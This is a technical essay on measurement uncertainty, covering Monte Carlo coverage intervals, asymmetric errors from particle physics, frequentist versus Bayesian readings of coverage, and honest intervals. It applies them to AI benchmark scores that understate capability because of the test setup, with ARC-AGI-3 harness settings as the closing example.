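| Distribution of the excess | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, from 0 to C₀ | C₀/2 | C₀²/12 |
| Half-normal (the right half of a bell curve centred on zero) | σ√(2/π) | σ²(1 − 2/π) |

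Suppose the chemist adds drops of 0.05 mL and the reaction is equally likely to have finished at any point during the last drop. The mean excess is then 0.025 mL, with a standard deviation of 0.014 mL. After adding 20.00 mL, the chemist reports 19.975 mL and combines the 0.014 mL with the other uncertainty components as a root sum of squares.

After this correction the remaining error averages zero, as the GUM requires. But the formula for u_c carries forward only a mean and a standard deviation, and the usual coverage factors are based on a roughly normal total error. That is reasonable when the one-sided effect is a small part of the total error, but if it dominates, the total error is asymmetric too.

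### The Monte Carlo method

For such cases, Supplement 1 to the GUM, by JCGM (2008), replaces the formula with a Monte Carlo method, meaning a calculation with random numbers. For the AI model's score of 62, it works like this:

1. Write down a model of the measurement. Here the true score is Y = X + S, where X is the score without its random error and S is the shortfall.
2. Give each input a distribution. X is normal with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 2.5. S might be rectangular between 0 and 8.
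3. Draw a random value for each input and put them into the model. If the draws are 60.9 and 5.3, then Y is 66.2.
4. Repeat this many times, typically a million.
5. Take the average of the million values of Y as the estimate and their standard deviation as its standard uncertainty.
6. Sort the values from smallest to largest and choose an interval that contains 95% of them.

The values can be drawn using a random number r distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, since 8r then has a rectangular distribution from 0 to 8 and −4 ln r has an exponential distribution with a mean of 4.

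JCGM recommends at least 200,000 draws for a 95% interval. With a million draws, the least stable limit in the examples below varies by about 0.03 points between runs. With 10,000, it would vary by about 0.25. More draws reduce this variation but add no information about the shortfall.

The 95% here is a degree of belief, given the assumed distributions. When the test has one fixed shortfall, the proportion of such intervals that contain the true value may differ from 95%.

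### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

Many intervals contain 95% of the sorted values. JCGM's "probabilistically symmetric" interval, which statisticians usually call equal-tailed, leaves out 2.5% at each end. With a million values, it runs from the 25,000th to the 975,000th. To find the shortest interval, the computer tries every starting point from the 1st value to the 50,000th, goes up 950,000 places from each, and keeps the pair of values with the smallest difference.

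The equal-tailed and shortest intervals are the same if the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. If it is skewed, the shortest interval is narrower because it leaves out more of the long tail. In one of JCGM's examples, the equal-tailed interval is 1.76 long and the shortest is 1.69. The shortest leaves out 0.6% of the probability below it and 4.4% above.

The difference is greatest when the most probable value is also the smallest possible one. JCGM's example is a microwave power meter that reflects a little of the power it should absorb. The lost fraction is X₁² + X₂², where X₁ and X₂ describe the reflected wave, so it can't be negative. Both have an estimate of 0 and a standard uncertainty of 0.005. The results, in millionths of the power, are:

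| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GUM formula, first-order terms | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| GUM formula, higher-order terms | 0 | −98 to 98 |
| Monte Carlo, shortest interval | 50 | 0 to 150 |

The first-order formula gives zero uncertainty because the loss is flat around zero. The higher-order formula gives the correct standard uncertainty but places half of its interval below zero, although the loss cannot be negative. The true distribution is exponential, so the loss has a 14% chance of exceeding 98.

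An equal-tailed interval would run from 1 to 184. It excludes the values closest to zero, which are the most probable, so the shortest interval seems the better description here. When the estimate of X₁ is 0.05 instead of 0, the skewness almost disappears. The Monte Carlo interval is then 1,590 to 3,543, and the GUM formula gives 1,515 to 3,485.

### Three distributions for the shortfall

Suppose the testers believe the shortfall averages 4 points but aren't sure of its size in this test. The table gives results for three distributions with that mean. The last column is the ordinary symmetric interval, built from the same mean and variance with k = 1.96.

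| Shortfall | Its standard deviation | Standard uncertainty of the true score | Equal-tailed 95% interval | Shortest 95% interval | Mean ± 1.96 standard uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, 0 to 8 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 59.4 to 72.6 | 59.4 to 72.6 | 59.3 to 72.7 |
| Half-normal | 3.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 to 74.6 | 58.7 to 74.0 | 58.3 to 73.7 |
| Exponential | 4.0 | 4.7 | 58.9 to 77.5 | 57.9 to 75.7 | 56.8 to 75.2 |

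All three have a mean of 66, the same as the corrected score when the shortfall was known exactly. The intervals are wider than the earlier 61 to 71 because they include the uncertainty of the shortfall. The limits for the exponential shortfall, unlike SUMU's, are asymmetric even about 66, at +11.5 and −7.1.

This example is simple enough to check without random numbers. Let t be the distance from 62 to the upper end of the equal-tailed interval, and u = 2.5. The probability that the true score is more than t above 62 is, apart from negligible terms,

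- (u/8)·[φ(z) − z·Φ(−z)] for the rectangular shortfall, where z = (t − 8)/u and φ is the height of the standard bell curve,
- 2Φ(−t/√(u² + σ²)) for the half-normal, where σ = 5.01 gives a mean of 4,
- exp(u²/(2 × 4²) − t/4) for the exponential.

Setting each of these to 2.5% gives the upper ends. For the rectangular shortfall z is 1.02, so t = 8 + 1.02 × 2.5 = 10.55. The half-normal gives t = 2.24 × 5.60, or about 12.6, and the exponential gives

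t = 4 ln 40 + 2.5²/8 = 14.76 + 0.78 = 15.54.

### The upper limit depends on the assumed tail

The lower ends of the equal-tailed intervals differ by only half a point, but the upper ends differ by 5 points. The true score can be near the lower end only if the shortfall is small and the measured score was too high by chance. Because the shortfall can't go below zero, that end depends mostly on the random error, whose size the testers know. The true score can be near the upper end only if the shortfall is large, and the three distributions assign different probabilities to large shortfalls.

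The exponential shortfall has a larger standard deviation, which alone would raise the upper end from 72.7 to 75.2, as the last column shows. This accounts for about half of the 5-point disagreement, and the long tail accounts for the rest.

JCGM's rules for choosing a distribution don't settle the matter. They use the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that adds the least information to what the laboratory already knows. If it knows only a lower and an upper limit, this is the rectangular distribution. If it knows only that a quantity isn't negative and has a best estimate of 4, it is the exponential. So the upper end is 72.6 if the testers are sure that the shortfall can't exceed 8 points, and 77.5 if they have no such limit. (JCGM also has a distribution for limits that are themselves inexact, but it blurs both ends equally, so it would allow negative shortfalls.)

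Suppose the testers have carefully measured the shortfalls of 20 comparable tests to find out which tail is right. A single shortfall well above 8 would rule out the rectangular distribution, but the half-normal and the exponential differ mainly in how often they produce very large values. A shortfall above 12 points has a probability of 1.7% under the half-normal and 5% under the exponential. The chance that none of the 20 exceeds 12 is therefore 71% under the half-normal and 36% under the exponential, so finding none would be only weak evidence for the half-normal. Separating the two with any confidence by counting such cases would take hundreds of tests, all of which would have to resemble the one in question.

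The choice of interval matters as well. These are the probabilities that the true score is above or below each one:

| Shortfall | Above the shortest interval | Above mean ± 1.96 | Below mean ± 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Half-normal | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Exponential | 3.9% | 4.4% | 0.3% |

The ordinary symmetric interval contains the true score with a probability of about 95% in all three cases, so someone who cares only about total coverage would gain little from a simulation. But with an exponential shortfall, nearly all the misses are above the interval. The shortest interval has the same fault to a lesser degree, because it is made narrower by leaving out more of the upper tail. For an AI model that might be more capable than its score suggests, the equal-tailed interval is the better choice, because the chance that the true score lies above its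 upper end is fixed at 2.5%.

### Asymmetric errors in particle physics

Particle physicists often publish results with unequal limits, usually for a 68% interval rather than a 95% one. For example, one measurement of the Higgs boson's width is 4.5 MeV, with limits of +3.3 and −2.5 MeV. Particle physicists have argued for more than twenty years about how to handle such results.

Asymmetric intervals cause problems when two of them are added. The usual practice is to add the central values and to combine the upper limits and the lower limits separately in quadrature. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes this as the standard procedure, although its author knew of no written source for it. An earlier paper, *Asymmetric Systematic Errors*, had rejected it as "unjustifiable".

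D'Agostini's *Asymmetric Uncertainties* shows how large the error can be when asymmetric intervals are combined in the usual way. In its example, a quantity between −1 and 1 has a triangular distribution that peaks at 0.5. A physicist might report the peak and a 68% interval, which gives 0.50 with limits of +0.22 and −0.66. The mean is only 0.17, because most of the distribution is to the left of the peak. For the sum of ten such independent quantities, adding the peaks and combining the limits in quadrature gives 5.00 with limits of +0.69 and −2.07. The correct result is 1.70 ± 1.32. The first interval, 2.93 to 5.69, has only about a 17% chance of containing the true sum.

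The central value is wrong because peaks, unlike means, don't add. The shape is also wrong, as *Asymmetric Errors* (Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev, 2024) explains. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent errors becomes nearly symmetric. But if every error has limits in a ratio of 3 to 1, combining each side in quadrature preserves that ratio however many errors there are.

The same thing would happen to AI scores. Suppose a model scores 62 on each of sixteen different tests, and the shortfalls are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 4. The testers publish each score as 62 with 95% limits of +15.5 and −3.1. A reader who averages the scores in the usual way gets limits of +3.9 and −0.8, which give an interval from 61.2 to 65.9. The average of the true scores has a mean of 66 and a standard uncertainty of 4.7/√16 = 1.2, so it falls inside that interval about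 half the time.

Barlow and colleagues propose converting each result into a mean, a variance and a measure of skewness, adding these up, and converting the totals back into a central value with two limits. If two errors both have limits of +1.5 and −0.5, the usual procedure leaves the central value unchanged and gives combined limits of +2.12 and −0.71. The simplest of their models raises the central value by 0.41 and gives limits of +1.93 and −0.97. They advise physicists who won't move the central value to go back to symmetric errors.

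The shift isn't always needed, because asymmetric limits don't always describe the same thing. Suppose an experiment counts 4 background events from one source and 5 from another. Physicists set the limits on such counts by comparing how well different true rates would explain the data. The total is 9, with limits of +3.34 and −2.68, and the central value does not shift. The usual procedure still exaggerates the asymmetry, giving +3.49 and −2.55.

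Even the direction of the limits can be ambiguous. Barlow and colleagues imagine an instrument whose readings scatter up to about 5 units above the true value but only about 1 unit below it. If it reads 11.7, a physicist describing the scatter would write +5.0 and −1.0. The limits for the true value are reversed, +1.0 and −5.0, because a reading that is far off is probably too high. Under-elicitation lowers scores, so the interval for the true score has to extend further above the measured score than below it. Testers who publish unequal limits should state whether the limits describe the scatter of readings or the true value.

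D'Agostini goes further and argues that every result published with asymmetric uncertainties is biased, which seems too strong. An interval from 58.9 to 77.5 describes well where the true score might be, and misleads only when someone treats 62 as the best estimate. But D'Agostini's resulting advice to always publish the mean and standard deviation, and to add the shape of the distribution if it is skewed, is sound. For the exponential shortfall, that means reporting 66 with a standard uncertainty of 4.7 as well as the interval.

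The physicists also have a counterpart to the GUM's cosine error. They move an uncertain input up and down by one standard deviation to see how it affects the result, and sometimes the result moves the same way both times. D'Agostini has no doubt that the central value needs a shift in this case. Barlow and colleagues give formulas for the mean and variance, which reduce to the GUM's half-normal formulas when the two movements of the result are equal. If the effect is important, however, they advise repeating the analysis with more points, since two are not enough to describe it.

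Barlow (2025) advises physicists in the lecture *Systematics* to avoid asymmetric errors where possible. This makes sense for an analysis with dozens of small effects, whose skewness mostly disappears in the total. It is less helpful for the AI score, where an exponential shortfall contributes 72% of the variance. For unavoidable skewed errors, Barlow and colleagues strongly recommend doing the calculation with at least two different distribution shapes. The testers would report upper limits of 74.6 with the half-normal and 77.5 with the exponential, so a reader could see how much the limit depends on the shape.

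## What coverage means when a systematic error is fixed

For a shortfall that could be anything from 0 to 8 points, the Monte Carlo method gave an interval of 59.4 to 72.6 for the true score of an AI model that scored 62. The "95%" attached to it could mean three things:

- Fixed coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true score when the testers repeat this test and the shortfall keeps its one real value.
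- Average coverage is the share over many tests with different shortfalls.
- A degree of belief is how sure someone should be that this one interval contains the true score, given what they thought about the shortfall beforehand.

The interval reaches from 2.55 points below the measured score to 10.55 above it. The true score is the measured score plus the shortfall s minus the random error, so the interval contains it when the random error is between s − 10.55 and s + 2.55. With u = 2.5, that gives

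fixed coverage = Φ((s + 2.55)/2.5) − Φ((s − 10.55)/2.5).

| Real shortfall | Fixed coverage | True score above the interval | True score below the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | under 0.1% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 96.5% | under 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 96.5% | 3.4% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 84.6% | 15.4% | under 0.1% |

The average coverage over all shortfalls s from 0 to 8 is 95.0%, with 2.5% of the intervals too low and 2.5% too high. The degree of belief is also 95% for someone who thinks every shortfall in that range is equally likely and had no prior opinion about the model's score. Both figures come from the same integral over s, but the distribution of s comes from a collection of real tests for the average coverage and from somebody's judgement for the degree of belief.

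Repeating the test doesn't bring fixed coverage closer to 95%, because every run has the same shortfall, and more runs make the worst case worse. Suppose that all of the 2.5 is scatter between runs, that the average stays at 62, and that the testers recalculate the Monte Carlo interval each time:

| Runs averaged | Interval | Coverage if the shortfall is 4 | Coverage if it is 0 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
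| 1 | 59.4 to 72.6 | 99.1% | 85% |
| 4 | 61.2 to 70.8 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 16 | 61.9 to 70.1 | over 99.9% | 57% |
| 100 | 62.2 to 69.8 | over 99.9% | 26% |

With unlimited runs, the interval would be 62.2 to 69.8, which leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the assumed shortfalls. It would contain the true score every time if the actual shortfall were between 0.2 and 7.8, and never otherwise.

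The misses also cluster. Suppose someone reads reports on 100 models, each tested once with the same tools and the same shortfall. At 95% coverage, they might expect about five intervals to be wrong. About one is wrong if the shared shortfall is 4, but about 15 are wrong if it is 8, and all of those understate the model.

### When there is a population of biases

Average coverage requires a real collection of biases, such as those of instruments from one production line. The biases of the position indicators that read about 0.5% too high had a standard deviation of 0.1%, which their manufacturer could measure by testing a batch. Someone who buys an untested indicator gets a random draw from that batch.

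The draw has to be random, though. Willink and White's *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis* describes a medical test that detects 80% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. If 1% of the population has the disease, a randomly chosen person who tests positive has a 7.5% chance of having it. But someone who went to the doctor with symptoms isn't a random draw from the population. If 10% of such patients have the disease, the chance is 47%, and often nobody knows what percentage of them have it. The same problem arises with an indicator that a customer returned because it seemed to read wrong.

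Even a real population may be the wrong one for a particular decision. Willink and White explain the purpose of uncertainty analysis with the example of a biscuit factory that must put 200 g in each packet. The law tolerates only a small share of slightly underweight packets, so the factory adds a safety margin for the errors of its balance. They assume for simplicity that these errors average zero. Suppose instead that the readings of any one balance scatter with a standard deviation of 1 g, and that biases among balances of this make average zero, also with a standard deviation of 1 g. The factory fills each packet until the balance shows 200 g plus the margin. The combined standard deviation is 1.41 g, so a margin of 1.645 × 1.41 = 2.3 g keeps 95% of packets at or above 200 g, averaged over all factories with such balances.

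In a factory whose balance is accurate, 1% of packets are underweight, compared with 37% in a factory whose balance reads 2 g high. The average across factories is the right figure for the manufacturer of the balances, or for a government estimating the total shortfall in biscuits across the country. It is little use to the factory with the bad balance, because an inspector will judge that factory on its own packets.

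The testers of the AI model have less evidence than the factory. They chose their range of 0 to 8 points by judgement, and this test's shortfall was not drawn at random from a known set. A record of earlier shortfalls would help only if the earlier models and tools resembled the present ones.

### The frequentist objection

For a frequentist, a probability is a long-run frequency, so it applies only to something repeatable. A model's true score is one fixed number, which is either between 59.4 and 72.6 or not. Willink and White therefore judge a method of calculating uncertainty by how often its intervals contain the true value. At least the stated share should do so, and the intervals should be as narrow as that allows. They think Supplement 1 fails this test and that the GUM's move towards Bayesian statistics, in which probabilities can describe beliefs, was a mistake. *In pursuit of a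 fit-for-purpose uncertainty guide* also calls the move misguided.

Their best evidence comes from quantities near a physical limit. Suppose someone measures two components of a signal, X₁ and X₂, to find its magnitude √(X₁² + X₂²), and the true value of both is zero. Random errors make the measured components slightly positive or negative, but the magnitude can't be negative. Every value the Monte Carlo method draws for it is above zero, so an equal-tailed interval also starts above zero and misses the true value every time. A shortfall of exactly zero is a similar case, because it lies at the edge of what the testers think possible.

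The case is weaker away from a limit. Willink and White take two quantities whose true values are both 10, measured with a standard deviation of 3, and report that the interval for the sum of their squares contains the true value less than 90% of the time. A direct calculation gives about 95%, although the interval misses on one side about 3.7% of the time and on the other about 1.2%. Some of their other complaints don't concern systematic errors. For example, Supplement 1 gives intervals about 1.7 times as wide as necessary when a result combines many inputs and each is based on only four readings.

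A frequentist need not want coverage to be assessed with the systematic error held fixed. Willink and White count successes over independent measurement problems, each of which can have its own systematic error. They approve of treating a systematic error as a single draw from a "parent distribution" of possible errors, as the American engineers Coleman and Steele do in their textbook. They also argue that the BIPM's 1980 working group meant the same thing. The contents of Willink's *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability* include a section on "average confidence".

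If the shortfalls of many tests really were spread evenly between 0 and 8, the Monte Carlo interval would therefore pass Willink and White's test. The objection applies when the distribution is made up. Their own account of the history weakens their position, because the working group's report, in a passage they quote, leaves the shape of the distribution to the experimenter's "personal preference". Repetition cannot test a frequency that someone chose by preference, so by their own standard it is really a degree of belief.

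Other critics refuse to treat a fixed error as random. *Generalized Gaussian Error Calculus* describes an approach that drops this treatment for unknown systematic errors, much as Colclough wanted for the constant part of an error. The approach avoids inventing a population of possible errors, but it requires a limit on the error's size instead.

### The reply from states of knowledge

De Courtenay and Grégis (2017) argue that metrologists replaced frequentist methods with Bayesian ones because frequentist methods couldn't handle systematic errors, but challenge the outlook that came with the change. The JCGM poster *150 Years of Uncertainty* describes the distributions in Supplement 1 as representing a state of knowledge.

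People who read the percentage this way don't accept long-run success as the right test. *On the long-run success rate of coverage intervals* (2008) examines that test through an example, and *On the meaning of coverage probabilities* uses two more examples to argue that a coverage probability can only be a degree of belief.

The table of fixed coverages shows why this position is reasonable. The testers can't use the 84.6% directly because they don't know that the shortfall is 8. If they did, they would add 8 points to the score and report 70 ± 5. They know only that the shortfall is between 0 and 8, and they have no reason to favour any part of that range, so 95% is a fair statement of their confidence in the interval from 59.4 to 72.6.

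But the 95% figure reflects what the testers know, and a reader may know something else. Someone who has seen the same tools miss 7 or 8 points on other models has good reason to be less than 95% confident that the interval contains the true score. The figure is only as reliable as the rectangular distribution behind it, which the testers can't check with this test. They could count how many of many published intervals turned out to contain the true score. That would measure average coverage, so a Bayesian who wants evidence of good judgement ends up counting successes, as Willink and White do.

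The GUM doesn't settle which reading is right. *An Interpretation of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (Kacker, 2000) finds that the GUM mixes frequentist and Bayesian concepts ambiguously. According to Willink and White, Type A evaluations are frequentist, while Type B evaluations seem to give a fixed unknown quantity a distribution. *Truth and Uncertainty at the Crossroads* (Possolo, 2021), a referee's report on a paper about this dispute, notes that "degree of belief" occurs once in the GUM's main text, and "Bayesian" only in the title of a reference. Possolo describes the Monte Carlo method as neither frequentist nor Bayesian, because it only works out the consequences of the input distributions. The meaning of the 95% therefore depends on where those distributions came from.

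### Coverage of the next draw

In *Coverage Intervals*, Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021) agree that the GUM leans towards a state-of-knowledge interpretation, but note that it contains no example of a Bayesian interval. They suggest a different meaning for Monte Carlo intervals.

Suppose a computer draws seven values from a continuous distribution and sorts them. These values divide the number line into eight slots: one below the smallest value, six between neighbours and one above the largest. An eighth draw is equally likely to have any rank among the eight, so it has a one-in-eight chance of falling into each slot, whatever the shape of the distribution. Joining seven neighbouring slots therefore gives an interval with an 87.5% chance of containing the next draw. With a million draws, joining 950,000 neighbouring slots gives 95%. Stoudt and colleagues conclude that a Monte Carlo interval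 is a prediction interval for the next value from the same distribution.

The interval isn't guaranteed to contain anything else, such as the distribution's mean. As an example, they construct a distribution that takes the value 1/9 with probability 1/3, the value 1/3 with probability 17/27 and the value 27 with probability 1/27. The middle 75% of the draws run from 0.11 to 0.33, but the mean is 1.25 because of the rare value of 27. However many draws the computer makes, the interval will practically always miss the mean. They attribute much of the criticism of Monte Carlo intervals to people expecting this kind of coverage.

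The argument is correct and doesn't depend on any assumption about what a probability is. But for the AI model, it shows only that the computer's next simulated score has a 95% chance of being between 59.4 and 72.6. This is informative about the real model only if its true score resembles a draw from the simulated distribution. Willink and his opponents disagree about whether it does.

The definition of uncertainty is also in dispute. JCGM's 2023 introduction to the GUM defines it as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, object that this turns a mathematical quantity into a psychological one, and that it ties uncertainty to a single true value, which most measurands don't have. They would keep the GUM's own definition, which refers to a spread of values, and generalise it. The choice of definition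 doesn't affect coverage, so the testers' interval will still miss 15% of the time if the shortfall is 8.

### A limit on a bias of either sign

Testers who don't want to rely on a population or on anyone's beliefs can ask for an interval whose coverage is at least 95% for every fixed bias within a stated limit. Statisticians call this an honest interval.

Economists need these intervals when they estimate the height of a curve at one point by averaging the data in a window around it. A wider window reduces the scatter but takes in more of the curve's bend, which biases the estimate by an unknown amount. Assuming a limit on how sharply the curve can bend also limits the bias. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2016) replaces the usual 1.96 with a larger critical value that allows for the worst bias within that limit.

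Suppose that the bias is somewhere between −B and +B, and let t = B/u. The interval is y ± cv(t) × u, where cv(t) solves

Φ(cv − t) − Φ(−cv − t) = 0.95.

A normal variable with mean t and standard deviation 1 is within cv(t) of zero 95% of the time. The resulting interval is the chemists' exact symmetric interval with the limit B in place of a known bias. The coverage of a symmetric interval falls as the bias moves away from zero, so an interval with 95% coverage when the bias is at the limit has more than 95% when the bias is smaller in magnitude.

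| Limit on the bias ÷ u | Critical value | 1.96 plus the limit ÷ u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.96 |
| 1.6 | 3.24 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 3.96 |

The last column adds the whole limit to the ordinary interval. As Armstrong and Kolesár explain, this is wider than necessary because the bias can't be large in both directions at once. Unless the limit is small, nearly all the misses are on one side, so 1.645 plus the limit is enough.

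This gives a sound reason for sometimes leaving a small bias uncorrected. The nitrate laboratory's readings and its bias estimate both had a standard uncertainty of 1 mg/L, so a corrected result needs an interval of ± 1.96 × 1.41 = ± 2.8 mg/L for 95% coverage. If the chemists know from the chemistry of the method that the bias can't exceed 0.5 mg/L, they can skip the correction and report ± 2.2 mg/L, which gives at least 95% coverage for any bias within that limit. The two intervals are equally wide when the limit is about 1.1 mg/L. Unlike a significance test, this comparison uses a limit that the chemists set before looking at the estimate.

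### A limit on a one-sided effect

Under-elicitation lowers the score by 0 to 8 points. If the testers treated it as a bias of up to 8 points either way, they would get 62 ± 12.1, or 49.9 to 74.1, and most of the interval below 62 would be unnecessary. Armstrong and Kolesár note that one should first shift the estimate so that the largest positive and negative biases are equal in size. Adding 4 points gives 66, with a remaining bias of up to 4 points either way. Then t = 4/2.5 = 1.6, the critical value is 3.24, and the interval is 66 ± 8.1, or 57.9 to 74.1.

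Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, reach the same interval from a different problem. If some people in a survey don't answer, the data narrow the average answer only to a range, whose ends correspond to the lowest and highest answers that the missing people could have given. For the AI model, the estimated range is 62 to 70, of width Δ = 8. Imbens and Manski extend it by c × u at both ends, where c solves

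Φ(c + Δ/u) − Φ(−c) = 0.95.

With Δ/u = 3.2, c is 1.645, so the interval runs from 62 − 4.1 to 70 + 4.1.

A coverage factor of 1.96 allows a 2.5% chance of a miss at each end of the interval. But the true score can be close to only one end. If the shortfall is 8, the interval can practically only miss by being too low, and if it is 0, only by being too high. We can therefore allow the full 5% chance of a miss at each end, which gives a factor of 1.645.

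When the range is narrow, the true score is close to both ends and 1.645 is too small. It would give 93% coverage with a range of 1 point and 90% with no range. Testers who knew the shortfall only to within a point would also report a narrower interval than testers who knew it exactly, which is absurd. The equation for c prevents this by giving 1.80 for a range of 1 point and the usual 1.96 when there is no range.

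Imbens and Manski distinguish this interval from one that contains the whole range 95% of the time, which uses 1.96 at both ends and would run from 57.1 to 74.9. The wider interval suits someone who wants to know every score the test leaves open, but the model has only one true score, so the narrower interval is enough for most readers. The difference matters to readers who care only about the upper end. If the shortfall is 8, the true score exceeds the narrower interval's upper end, here 74.1, in 5% of repetitions, not 2.5%. Keeping that rate to at most 2.5% requires an upper end of 74.9.

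### The price of a guarantee

| Method | Interval | Width | Lowest coverage for shortfalls of 0 to 8 | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular Monte Carlo | 59.4 to 72.6 | 13.1 | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| Imbens and Manski | 57.9 to 74.1 | 16.2 | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Whole range | 57.1 to 74.9 | 17.8 | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Bias of up to 8 either way | 49.9 to 74.1 | 24.2 | 95.0% | 99.3% |

The Imbens–Manski interval is 24% wider than the Monte Carlo interval. If the shortfalls were spread evenly over the range, this width would be excessive, because average coverage would be 98.7%. For a single test with an unknown shortfall, 3 extra points seem a modest increase in return for reducing the worst miss rate from 15% to 5%.

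The guarantee also holds when runs are averaged. With sixteen runs, the Imbens–Manski interval narrows to 61.0 to 71.0, which is 2 points wider than the range it has to cover. Its coverage at a shortfall of 8 is still 95%. The Monte Carlo interval is 8.2 points wide, and its coverage there is 57%.

Everything depends on the limit of 8, however. Each point added to it raises the upper end by a point, so a limit of 12 would give 57.9 to 78.1. This is what happens if the testers use 8 and the real shortfall is larger:

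| Real shortfall | Monte Carlo | Imbens and Manski | Imbens and Manski, 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 59% | 80% | 6% |
| 12 | 28% | 52% | under 0.1% |

The random error in a single run gives some accidental protection against a wrong limit. Averaging sixteen runs leaves very little of that protection, so testers who average many runs have to be more careful about the limit.

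They can't get the limit from the runs, because the scores depend only on the true score minus the shortfall. A model with a true score of 66 and a shortfall of 4 produces the same pattern of scores as one with a true score of 70 and a shortfall of 8. In the economists' problem the data contain some information about the bend of the curve, but Armstrong and Kolesár cite proofs that even there nobody can estimate the limit from the data and keep the coverage without further assumptions. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) restates the consequence that the worst case determines the length of an honest interval even when the actual bias is small.

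The conclusion can depend on the limit. Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed a study that had found a large and significant effect on child mortality of helping US counties apply for Head Start, a federal programme for young children. The original intervals ignored the possible bias. Honest intervals, which allow for it, were much wider unless one was very optimistic about how straight the underlying curve was.

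They argue that methods that seem to avoid choosing a limit choose one implicitly. One can calculate that limit for the AI score. With u = 2.5, an interval that reaches from a points below the measured score to b points above it has at least 95% fixed coverage for shortfalls between about 4.1 − a and b − 4.1. For the rectangular Monte Carlo interval, that range is 1.6 to 6.4 points, noticeably narrower than the 0 to 8 that the testers put in. The exponential distribution has no upper limit, but its equal-tailed interval, 58.9 to 77.5, has this coverage only for shortfalls between 1.0 and 11.4 points. Testers who use a Monte Carlo interval could publish this range next to it, so that readers who think the shortfall is larger would know not to rely on the 95%.

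If the limit on the shortfall comes from other data, it has its own error rate. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's result for a range of estimated width implicitly assumes an unusually precise estimate of that width, so the testers can't simply replace the 8-point limit with a rough estimate. Vilfort (2026), in *Robust Inference for Weighted Estimands*, deals with a similar problem by using an upper confidence limit for the unknown quantity and adding the two error rates. If the testers' limit is right 95% of the time and they build a 95% interval on it, they can guarantee only 90% coverage. To guarantee 95%, they could allow a 2.5% error rate for each, which means using 1.96 instead of 1.645 and a more cautious limit on the shortfall. With a limit of 10 points instead of 8, the interval would run from 57.1 to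 76.9.

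## Measuring the shortfall of under-elicited AI capability scores

The AI testers' two figures, a shortfall of 4 points and an upper limit of 8, have so far been assumptions. Testers can get such figures from data by running the same model on the same tasks with a better setup and measuring how much the score rises. Whether that rise counts as a bias depends on how they define the measurand.

### Two measurands for one test

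ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that players must figure out without instructions. Its score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people need. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, runs models in two ways. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the November results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one.

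If the measurand is the result under the standard setup, the 70.3% score has no elicitation bias, just as a chemical method that defines its own measurand has no bias. This definition suits comparisons between models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize leaves company-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

If the measurand is the best score that an able user could obtain within a stated budget, 70.3% is 29.7 points too low. Under-elicitation is a bias only under this definition, which is also closer to what people usually mean by a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability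 presupposes a theory of what capability is. The theory here is that a failure counts against the model only if every better setup within the budget would also fail.

The definition of the measurand has to specify a budget, because someone can always spend more. It also has to specify the user. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A usable definition might be "the best score that a professional software engineer could get in two weeks, with $20,000 of model use and no fine-tuning". If fine-tuning would add another 10 points, those points belong to a different measurand and aren't part of this shortfall.

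Published results often mix the two definitions. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, without stating the setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6's score came from the standard setup and GPT-6's from the adapted one, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had compared them without saying so. GPT-6 scored 62.7% with the standard setup, so about 55 of the 92 points between the two models remain when both use it. Readers of many academic papers can't make this adjustment. *Frontier Lag* finds that capability claims typically omit how the researchers elicited the capability.

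### What lowers a score

The software around a model can discard information the model needs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of the model's early moves.

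Token limits can have a similar effect. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, on a 500-question mathematics test. The model scored 7.9% in its "thinking" mode, where it repeated itself until it reached the 32,768-token limit on 93% of the problems. With thinking off, the default, it scored 44% to 52% under the same limit.

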